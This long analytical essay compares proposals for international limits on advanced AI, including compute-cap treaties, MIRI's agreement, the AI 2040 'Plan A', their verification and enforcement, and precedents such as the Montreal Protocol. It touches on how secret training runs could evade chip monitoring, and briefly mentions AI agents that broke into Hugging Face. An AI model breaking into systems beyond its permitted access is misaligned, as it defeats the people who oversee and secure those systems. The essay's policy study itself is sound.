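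Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft treaty. Each state would report its own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate later about outside investigators and an international agency. States would report anyone they suspected of building a highly dangerous system to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China hold vetoes. The draft contains no sanctions, and a state could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without affecting any leading developer.

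The preamble repeats the UN Charter's phrase about "economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian" problems, but the treaty does little to address them. Article VII is a single sentence in which states promise, without specifying a sum, deadline or recipient, to work in good faith on measures to spread the benefits of safe AI worldwide, which repeats the imbalance of the NPT.

### MIRI's draft agreement

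Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft would also ban training above 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

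These limits are low. If a modern chip does between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, then 10²⁴ operations take 280,000 to 690,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's price of $5 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million to $3.5 million, which is very little for a large company. The lower threshold costs a hundredth as much to reach. AI Singapore's 8,700 chip-hours of language training would have passed it, so a project like that would probably need the coalition's permission.

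Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the same arithmetic, they would take two to five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only one to three weeks to reach 10²². Inspectors would therefore have much longer to find them before they reached the higher number, so the rule would help enforce the ban at 10²⁴ much more than the lower threshold at 10²². It would also apply to the 200-chip national cluster that a low-income country might buy.

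The coalition would find chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, to check that they were running existing models and not training new ones. Devices on the chips would later do some of this checking.

A limit on chips would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would reach the level that takes 10²⁴ now, without needing permission. The draft therefore also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check compliance by interviewing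 researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council that governs the agreement and could admit other powerful states. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a state worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. *Article IX*, on the book's website, suggests that parties might treat a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

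The restrictions could last for decades. One possible condition for lifting them is years of demonstrated success in *alignment* research, which tries to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. The draft would allow self-driving cars and other specialised systems, and suggests that members might receive security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". Such access could encourage a country with few chips to join, but the main text does not specify how much members would get or who would pay for it.

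### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a very different proposal in July 2026. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call this Plan A and stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen told Axios that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

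In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029. According to *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, each declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs while negotiators work out permanent rules. Companies can still run their existing models. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) estimates that good verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Training then resumes, with fast growth in the early 2030s and another pause in the mid-2030s, once models have reached the level of human geniuses. Researchers use that pause for alignment work before anyone deploys such models by the million.

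Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, the leading companies would publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, a policy the plan calls total research transparency. On its *AI 2040* website, the project says it expects this to let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Secrecy would no longer bring much advantage, so companies would have less reason to race. Governments would also auction permits for new computing power and robots and pay the income to citizens, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

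Auditors would work in data centres and chip factories to verify compliance. Scott Alexander, who worked on a draft of the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China could then each be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were in monitored sites. The deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. *5 Plan A scenarios* describes one way to arrange this, which is to put the computing power in third countries within sight of both sides' armed forces.

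| | Compute cap (Miotti) | MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No systems above 10²⁴ operations; no human-level AI of any size | No new training above 10²⁴; no research towards superintelligence | A pause, controlled growth, then another pause at the level of human geniuses |
| Lower threshold | 10²¹, for regulation | 10²², for approval and monitoring | Later limits depend on ability |
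| Verification | States report their own chips; inspections to be negotiated | Chip tracking, resident inspectors, intelligence, interviews | Auditors in data centres and chip factories; published research |
| Penalties | Reports to the Security Council | Export controls and sanctions, then disruption | Destruction of the cheater's data centres |
| Uses that stay free | Systems below 10²¹ | Existing models, specialised systems, small training runs | Existing models during the first pause |
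| Sharing of benefits | A promise to cooperate | Possible access to computing for permitted uses | Open algorithms, access to models, payments to citizens |

Plan A gives China the most, because published American algorithms would help Chinese companies catch up. An agreement that froze both countries where they stood would keep China behind, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing would never accept permanent second place. But Plan A would require American companies to give away their most valuable secrets, which makes it hard to win support for the plan in Washington. Salib thinks the United States must also be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

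MIRI's group and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how long a halt should last. *Executive summary* warns that the risk of someone secretly building superintelligence grows the longer a pause lasts, and Plan A assumes that governments have about ten years before computing power becomes too hard to track. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how difficult alignment will be, and that leaders could always end a long halt early. Their research ban is meant to keep secret projects from becoming easier. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether governments could stop scientists from improving algorithms for decades.

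### Political support

On 21 September 2026, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Støre had told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

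The launch text names 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland and the Commission's president. News accounts often speak of 22 countries, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day after the launch. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed at the launch, as did Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which have also signed the WAICO agreement. The United States, China, Britain, France and India did not.

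The leaders asked companies to adopt safety procedures that include compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution to set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

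None of this is a ban, a pause or a cap. Compulsory testing comes closest to a licence, but the leaders did not say who could stop a release if a model failed. They also wanted better oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published in November, also calls for both safety and access, saying that advanced AI should be safe, secure and "widely available to all".

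Campaigners want governments to go much further and prohibit superintelligence. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that states should not wait for another warning shot. In the 2023 draft, Miotti reasoned that companies know their systems could be dangerous but cannot stop while their rivals continue, and that abilities are growing faster than safety research. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support.

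The Future of Life Institute proposed licensing and criminal liability after the Security Council briefing. The institute's Aguirre also called for a halt to the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that improves itself, and for countries to shut non-compliant companies out of their markets. Closing markets is one of the more practical ideas because any country with enough customers could do it without waiting for a treaty.

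Many American voters would probably welcome a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll is weaker evidence that they would support a treaty, because people may dislike AI's speed for reasons such as electricity bills or lost jobs.

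### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. This would work somewhat like licensing, but the proposal does not assign anyone to give approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

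OpenAI suggests *perplexity* as a common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of text fragments in the test, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity has the advantage of measuring the finished model, so it would reflect better algorithms as well as more chips. But Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

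The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic said on the day of OpenAI's proposal that it was delaying the training of its next models by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently slow down for a while, but several have weakened their promises to pause alone, so probably only a shared rule would last. Altman and Brockman did not mention a role for governments, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published proposals for legislation a few hours earlier.

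### The case for leaving development out

Drafters of a treaty on dangerous AI have good reasons to leave development aims to others, most obviously speed. MIRI's agreement could start with two governments, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so that the coalition can react quickly. A treaty that also had to settle who pays for data centres in Africa would need to involve finance ministries and donors, and include a way to choose recipients. The UN's proposed global fund still had no recorded pledges in July 2026, and a safety treaty tied to it might have had to wait too.

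A narrow treaty can also set clearer duties. A government required to stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations knows what it must do. It is much less clear when a government has broken Miotti's Article VII, which only requires it to collaborate in good faith.

A treaty that only restricts AI is easier to check in one respect, because it leaves out general aims such as closing the AI divide, which nobody can verify. But precise promises of help are easier to verify than restraint, so a sensible treaty would leave out the vague aims and could still include such promises.

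Combining limits and aid in one treaty also gives states an excuse to cheat. A government disappointed with its aid could claim that it no longer had to respect the limits. Iran already complains about the NPT in roughly these terms. And if states receive chips as a reward for joining, each delivery gives inspectors another place to watch. Scher and colleagues warn that tracking becomes harder as AI hardware spreads.

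### Could anyone enforce a limit?

The tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a layperson's review of the research, concludes that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean switching off data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. That would interrupt the hospitals and businesses that use existing models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful about simple methods, because inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Cameras would show whether chips left a building, but not whether the chips inside were training a new model. Panda advises doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

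Even a nearly complete count of chips might miss too many. Plan A might fail to monitor 1.5 per cent of them, which in a country with a million advanced chips would be 15,000, enough to carry out 10²⁴ operations in one or two days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. They are right if even one modest secret run could be disastrous. Plan A treats the risk as less serious because it expects the open projects, with far more chips, to stay well ahead of any hidden one.

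Sceptics also ask what happens if someone finds a way to build superintelligence with little computing power. In an online debate about *AI 2040*, one reader defended the plan by estimating that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on having large numbers of chips, so small laboratories would have few chances of a breakthrough. MIRI's group takes the possibility more seriously and proposes the research ban to address it. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Alexander's blog, responds to the related fear that governments would have to monitor home computers. It argues that a secret project would need 5 to 10 per cent of all the computers in the world, and that nobody could gather that many unnoticed. If sales of home computers roughly doubled, though, Plan A might require tradable permits for them or a redesign that made them useless for training.

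Delaying a treaty makes it harder to enforce. According to *Article VII* on the book's website, the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for running them, without further training, to contribute much towards superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later show how quickly such a judgement can go out of date. If existing models could do much of the research themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues concede would be far more invasive.

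Penalties such as sanctions and sabotage might stop a small state, but no coalition could safely bomb a data centre in the United States or China. Plan A tries to solve this by making each country's computers vulnerable to the other from the start. Both governments would have to accept this while they still distrusted each other, and a false alarm could destroy an industry or start a war. MIRI's group proposes to reach its agreement in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures. This seems the more realistic way to begin, although the early stages would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

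### Lost medicines and lost growth

Limiting AI would mean losing some of its benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI is already speeding up science and helping to find treatments, and that building smarter systems is imperative. If a treaty prevented a more capable model that would have found a cancer drug in 2029, some patients would die as a result. OpenAI's commercial interest in selling such models does not make the argument wrong.

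Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They say many benefits would survive, because people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones. The draft is meant to spare systems like the weather models in Malawi and India. Their main argument for accepting the losses is that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on dangers hundreds of times less likely.

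How convincing this argument is depends on the estimated risk. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten should accept a very large loss to reduce it, whereas someone who thinks it is one in a hundred thousand might reasonably put the patients first. It also depends on how much a treaty would lower the risk, which no one can calculate with any confidence. Patients would lose less under Plan A because development would continue for most of the decade.

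### Keeping the poor behind

A uniform limit would affect countries unequally. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese companies could keep selling large models they had already trained, while a Kenyan or Brazilian company could not train a new one of the same size. Two governments would hold the decisive seats, and countries that refused to join could not buy chips. Pakistan's complaint about safety measures that deny countries technology would apply much more to such a treaty than to a warning channel.

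The drafters' best answer is that poor countries would suffer from an AI catastrophe as much as rich ones, despite having no say in causing it. Scher and colleagues also argue that an unrestricted race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, a far more unequal arrangement than any treaty would be. Both points are strong if superintelligence is close, but they are less persuasive to a government that doubts this and sees two rich rivals agreeing to keep what they have.

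Plan A would serve poorer countries better, because it would publish the algorithms they lack. They would still be short of chips, and an auction gives permits to the highest bidders. *Executive summary* describes the citizen's dividend as an American response to unemployment, so it would not help Malawi. Poorer countries would need a reserved share of the permits, or of the income from selling them.

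MIRI's draft could remove one grievance with almost no downside. It already provides for a list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs. If the coalition put the adaptation of existing models to new languages on that list from the start, a ministry that wanted a chatbot in Chichewa would not have to wait for a decision by Washington and Beijing.

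## Broad and narrow mandates compared

Most governments want help with AI more than limits on it, while the people who draft treaties on superintelligence mostly want limits. One agreement could provide both, or separate bodies could provide one each. Existing arrangements offer some evidence on which works better, although they differ in much more than scope.

| Case | Scope | Members | Duties | Money | Results so far |
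|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear aid, safety and safeguards | 180 | Dues; inspections, mostly under the NPT | €436 million budget and €129 million for aid projects in 2026 | Routine inspections and aid; missed Iraq's secret programme |
| UN process | All civilian AI | 193 | None binding | $3 billion target for a fund; no pledges recorded by July 2026 | Two scientific publications, one Dialogue |
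| WAICO | Civilian AI, mainly development | 38 founders; one had ratified by early November 2026 | Dues, once in force | No budget yet | A signed agreement |
| AI summits | Advanced AI in 2023, almost all AI by 2026 | 28 countries in 2023, 90 in 2026 | Voluntary | Mostly from hosts and sponsors | A scientific report; safety frameworks from 12 of 20 companies |
| Disaster warning | Weather and flood data, forecasts, aid | 193 countries and territories in the WMO | Free exchange of core observations | Project grants, often small | AI forecasts in use in Malawi and India |
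| Shared compute, models and data | Access to AI | No common membership | Terms of each grant or licence | $400 million at Current AI's launch; first grants of $3.2 million | Language data and regional models |
| Safety institutes | Testing of advanced AI | 10 | None binding | Over $11 million pledged for research in 2024 | Three joint tests, one guide |
| US–China channel | AI incidents, with a wider dialogue | 2 | Warnings; no public threshold | None public | Still being set up in mid-November 2026 |
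| Draft treaties | Limits on the most advanced AI | None | Caps or pauses, with checks | No budget | No government has adopted one |

A mandate's scope alone does not predict how strict its members' obligations are. Neither the UN process, which covers all civilian AI, nor the network of safety institutes, which has a narrow task, binds anyone. The nuclear system, which both promotes and polices its technology, imposes the strictest duties.

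Age and steady income seem to matter more for results than the breadth of the mandate. The IAEA and the WMO have had founding treaties, compulsory dues and technical staff for decades, whereas the oldest of the AI bodies is about three years old. Some subjects are also harder to agree on than others. Hardly any government objects to better weather forecasts, but a cap on AI training threatens some of the world's most valuable companies, so the draft treaties would be hard to adopt whatever else they covered.

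Initiatives with narrow tasks have a better record than those with narrow subjects. Outsiders could check the companies' Seoul promises against a deadline, but the New Delhi initiatives had no deadline. An initiative can cover a wide field and still have a precise task. Early Warnings for All, for example, covers every country and many kinds of hazard but has one goal and one deadline.

### Open doors and shared values

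Guey and colleagues looked for a link between what an AI body is for and whom it admits. They read the founding statements of fifteen institutions and instruments in June 2026, and gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles. Their main index combines five of these scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also recorded how a country gets in. Averaging their scores for each type of entry gives the following pattern:

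| Who can join | Number of cases | Average orientation | Average weight on the AI divide (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state | 4 | +1.13 | 2.00 |
| A selected club | 3 | +0.17 | 1.00 |
| States in one region | 3 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| States with certain capabilities | 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| States with shared values | 4 | −1.25 | 0.25 |

Bodies open to every state lean towards development and sovereignty, while bodies that screen members for their values lean towards rights and safety. Scores for clubs and regions vary widely around their averages. For example, the African Union's AI strategy scores +1.5 and the EU's AI Act scores −2.

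The pattern depends heavily on China. Two of the four open cases are WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative it grew out of, which are nearly the same case counted twice. Across all fifteen cases, the correlation between breadth of membership and orientation is about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Without the two Chinese cases, it falls below 0.3.

The index is also lopsided, because it adds three scores and subtracts two. A text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, the same as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Because the index merges rights with safety, it cannot distinguish a human-rights treaty from a body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

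Guey and colleagues acknowledge that declarations tend to be broader than negotiated law, and that they had to judge WAICO by its stated intentions. They left out the International Telecommunication Union and the development banks because they consider these technical or functional agencies, not general rule-makers for AI. Leaving them out is reasonable for their main claim, that WAICO fills a gap among general AI bodies. But it makes the sample less useful for comparing broad and narrow mandates, since technical agencies like the WMO do much of the practical work.

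A month before the signing ceremony, the paper made three predictions about WAICO, one of which was that its members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies. SESEC names 37 of the 38 founders, and none of them belongs to the OECD. About three-quarters had been in none of the seven AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined, compared with 61 per cent of all UN members. The prediction holds, though the founders were only moderately more likely than UN members overall to have been absent from those initiatives.

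Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would set no political condition for entry, and the agreement contains none. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that membership would not affect countries' cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. Ludovika, a Hungarian university site, notes that members must accept the founding principles, but most governments can easily do so.

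The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which has merged its work with the OECD's, asks much more of new members. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. It pays €20,000 a year, and every existing member must agree to admit it. WAICO's Council must also approve new members, so it could still apply an unwritten political test.

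The last prediction was that WAICO and GPAI would have few members in common. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are among both GPAI's 46 countries and WAICO's 37 named founders. If 37 countries had joined WAICO at random, about nine would have been GPAI members. However, according to OECD figures, GPAI has only eight members from outside the OECD, and three of those eight joined WAICO. The gap therefore looks more like a decision by rich countries to stay away than a contest between two camps. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention, although Guey and colleagues place the two near opposite ends of their scale.

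All three predictions were fairly safe, because China had already promised open membership and reports of the likely invitees had circulated. The predictions about developing countries and GPAI also overlap, since GPAI consists mostly of rich countries. None of the three covers what WAICO will do. Guey and colleagues think it is most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a common position before larger meetings. One contributor to a round-up of views by CEIAS, a Central European think tank, considers China's bid for leadership in AI governance more aspirational than effective so far, but warns Europe not to dismiss it.

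### How two bad deals can make a good one

Issue linkage is the main theoretical argument for a broad mandate. Suppose that country A wants inspectors to visit the data centres of country B, while B wants a capacity package of training, equipment and money from A. The numbers below are invented. They stand for how much each government gains or loses compared with having no agreement:

| Agreement | A | B |
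|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | +10 | −3 |
| Capacity package only | −4 | +6 |
| Inspections and package | +6 | +3 |
| Inspections, package and a third issue | −1 | +4 |

B would refuse inspections by themselves, and A would refuse to pay for the package by itself. Together they leave both governments better off.

Suppose B's negotiators also ask A's companies to publish their training methods. A would lose 7 from this and B would gain only 1, because B has few engineers who could use the methods. A now expects to lose 1 overall, so it leaves, and B loses the 3 it would have had. B cannot rescue the larger deal by compensating A, since the extra demand is worth so little to B. If B had valued it at 9, it could have offered A something in return.

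James Sebenius, who had worked on the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, argued in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue or a party can create room for agreement or destroy it. Both happened in those talks. The United States liked the navigation rules in the resulting 1982 convention but rejected the treaty because of its rules on deep-seabed mining, and it has never joined.

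A bargain that would benefit both governments can still fail over who goes first. If A delivers the package first, B has its 6 and can refuse the inspections, since they would reduce its gain to 3. That would leave A with −4. If the inspections come first, A has its 10 and can refuse to deliver the package, leaving B with −3. Each government can foresee this, so neither wants to go first and they may never sign.

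Exchanging smaller amounts repeatedly can solve the problem. Suppose the figures describe one year of a deal with no end date, and A pays at the start of each year. B can cheat and gain 6 once, or keep its promises and gain 3 every year. Let *d* be the value to B today of one unit of gain next year. Keeping its promises is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*), which is at least 6 when *d* is one half or more. A government that expects to lose office soon might value future gains less than that. The result also depends on A discovering cheating promptly and then stopping payment for good.

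AI assistance fits this arrangement better when it is easy to stop, as hosted models and yearly grants are. Downloaded models and technical knowledge are hard to take back, and B cannot take back what A's inspectors have seen.

A more serious difficulty is that the countries asking for capacity are mostly not the ones whose restraint matters. American negotiators would gain a lot from inspecting China's computers and very little from inspecting Malawi's, but China does not need American training courses. It wants advanced chips, which Washington kept out of September's talks. The standard exchange of aid for inspections suits countries in between, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which can host large data centres but depend on foreign chips. The poorest countries can offer votes, incident reports and a refusal to host secret projects, which are worth less to the leading powers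 now than they may be if powerful AI becomes cheaper to train.

### Few members or many

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that governments design an institution to suit the problem it is meant to solve. They expected an institution to cover more subjects when many different states take part, when its members disagree over who should gain most, or when they are strongly tempted to cheat. Extra subjects give negotiators more to trade or withhold. They also expected states to be more selective about members when the temptation to cheat is strong.

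Competition over advanced AI creates a very strong temptation to cheat, so the theory points towards an agreement with few members that covers several subjects. No existing arrangement closely matches that description. The US–China channel has few members, but the negotiators removed the subject that China cares about most. The UN process covers many subjects and includes every country, but it has nothing it can withhold from a member. The theory predicts what sensible governments would choose, but it does not prove that such an agreement would work. Snidal later helped write the proposal for two-track AI summits, which would have reserved discussion of advanced AI for a small group.

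A related debate concerns an agreement's breadth (how many members it has) and depth (how far it makes them change their behaviour). George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group that starts with its keenest members and admits others later can achieve deeper cooperation than one that starts with everybody.

If nine governments would require 100 hours of outside testing for every advanced model but a tenth would accept only 10, a single rule that all ten must agree on would require 10 hours. Michael Gilligan pointed out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this result depends on everyone having to follow the same rule. A treaty could instead require 100 hours from nine members and 10 from the tenth, so that the tenth could join without lowering the others' standards.

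Gilligan's argument is a good reason not to exclude poorer countries merely because they cannot meet the strictest rules, but it is weaker when the regulated activity can move. A developer might set up in the tenth country to avoid 90 hours of testing, unless the other nine refused to buy models tested there. The debate is also about membership rather than subject matter, and a body with broad membership can still cover a narrow subject. The WMO's data policy, for example, applies to nearly every country but concerns only Earth observations.

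Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied some of these arguments to AI in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). One central organisation could resolve conflicts between rules and would spare small governments from sending staff to many meetings. But it would be slow to create, and a bad design could be very difficult to change. Separate forums can experiment and adapt, though governments can also choose whichever one suits them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to continue and advised governments to watch whether the separate bodies began to coordinate on their own. Six years later, there are many more bodies but still few formal links between them.

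### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol (1987) is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It controls a list of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to this clearly defined scope. Every UN member has joined, and the parties have phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

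The Montreal Protocol's clear scope did not persuade every country to join at first. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

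The fund pays only the extra cost of complying. If ordinary new equipment would have cost a factory $2 million and CFC-free equipment costs $3 million, the fund covers the additional $1 million. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves the money. In later agreements, the committee released the money in instalments, each after an independent check that the country had met its targets. If the money does not arrive, a developing country can report that this has left it unable to comply, and the other countries cannot start proceedings against it until all the parties have considered the matter.

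The Montreal Protocol therefore combines a narrow subject with a two-sided bargain. It pays poor countries in stages for a specific change, much as A might pay B for continued inspections. It also supports Gilligan's argument, because developing countries joined with later deadlines and the treaty remained strict. The treaty banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, which made it harder for producers to escape the rules by moving.

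The comparison with AI is less encouraging in other respects. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a company told not to train a more capable model may have no substitute to sell. The US government also calculated that avoiding skin cancers was worth far more to Americans than the cost of new chemicals. Cheating on CFCs can be detected by measuring the atmosphere, whereas no such measurement would reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, which researchers later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell soon afterwards.

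A similar fund for AI could pay for testing laboratories, security at data centres or staff to report incidents. This would cost far less than closing the AI divide, and donors could check what they had bought. But it would disappoint many governments, because compensating a country for the cost of safety does not give it the AI it lacks.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement links safety with benefits more ambitiously. Members of the World Health Organization adopted it on 20 May 2025 after three years of talks, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. Under its central exchange, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they produce them. They would donate at least half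 of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

The governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). They cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. A year and a half after the agreement was adopted, it is not yet binding on any government.

The delay has a lot to do with countries being asked to share pathogens before they receive vaccines. A laboratory can upload a genetic sequence in minutes, and every company in the world can copy it, but the vaccines arrive months later, if at all. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with a separate framework for influenza, in which manufacturers sign contracts promising supplies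 or other help in return for samples. The framework covers a single group of viruses and is already in operation.

Many developing countries want similar certainty from the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the central dispute as whether the annex should include complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to use when it negotiates with each manufacturer. More than 80 states had submitted their own drafts by December 2025. In July 2026 the African countries and the EU proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, but they differ on where to keep samples and data, on what terms to share them, and when a user would start to owe something in return.

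Negotiators missed their original deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year. A September round ended without agreement even on the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates nevertheless saw their positions converging and no reason to rush. After another round in November, governments repeated that they intended to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

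Linking safety to benefits has delayed the safety half, but a treaty that required only the sharing of pathogens might never have won over the governments that now insist on contracts. The same governments completed a narrower reform much more quickly, though it required nothing from manufacturers. In June 2024 they amended the WHO's existing health regulations, adding a higher level of international alert among other changes, and most of them have been bound by the amendments since September 2025.

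The United States rejected the amended regulations too, so a narrow mandate did not secure its support. It also stayed away from the assembly that adopted the Pandemic Agreement, its first absence since 1948, Caixin Global (2025) reported. Contracts may partly get around this problem, because an American manufacturer can sign one with the WHO even if its government has not joined the treaty. An AI body could likewise sign contracts with developers, who might, for example, supply emergency access to defensive models and receive incident reports in return. Governments would be wise to settle such contracts before asking countries to hand over information they cannot take back.

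### Separate bodies with firm links

Under a third design, separate bodies handle safety and development and coordinate their work. The Carnegie Endowment proposes dividing AI governance into four functions: scientific assessment, common standards, access to benefits, and collective security. Governments could start with voluntary agreements in each, since treaties on many AI subjects are not feasible for now.

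Carnegie's researchers concede that nobody would be in charge, which would make it harder to hold governments to account. They cite cyberspace as a warning of how far rivalry between major powers can split a field, and propose that countries agree on shared principles from the outset. Those principles might stop two bodies from writing contradictory rules, but would not by themselves make one party pay for another's capacity-building package.

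Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, divide the work by field instead. They recommend starting with agriculture, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity, where they think practical successes could build trust for harder subjects. Experience with weather forecasts supports the idea that practical cooperation can succeed, but there is less evidence that trust spreads from farming to advanced AI. Cybersecurity is also an odd choice for an easy start, because the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders.

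Their evidence also makes agreement look easier than it is. They analysed 714 policy documents, with some help from ChatGPT, and found that the approaches of four international organisations complement one another. But 71 per cent of the documents came from the OECD and NATO, neither of which includes China. The documents end in March 2024, before most of the competing Chinese and American initiatives.

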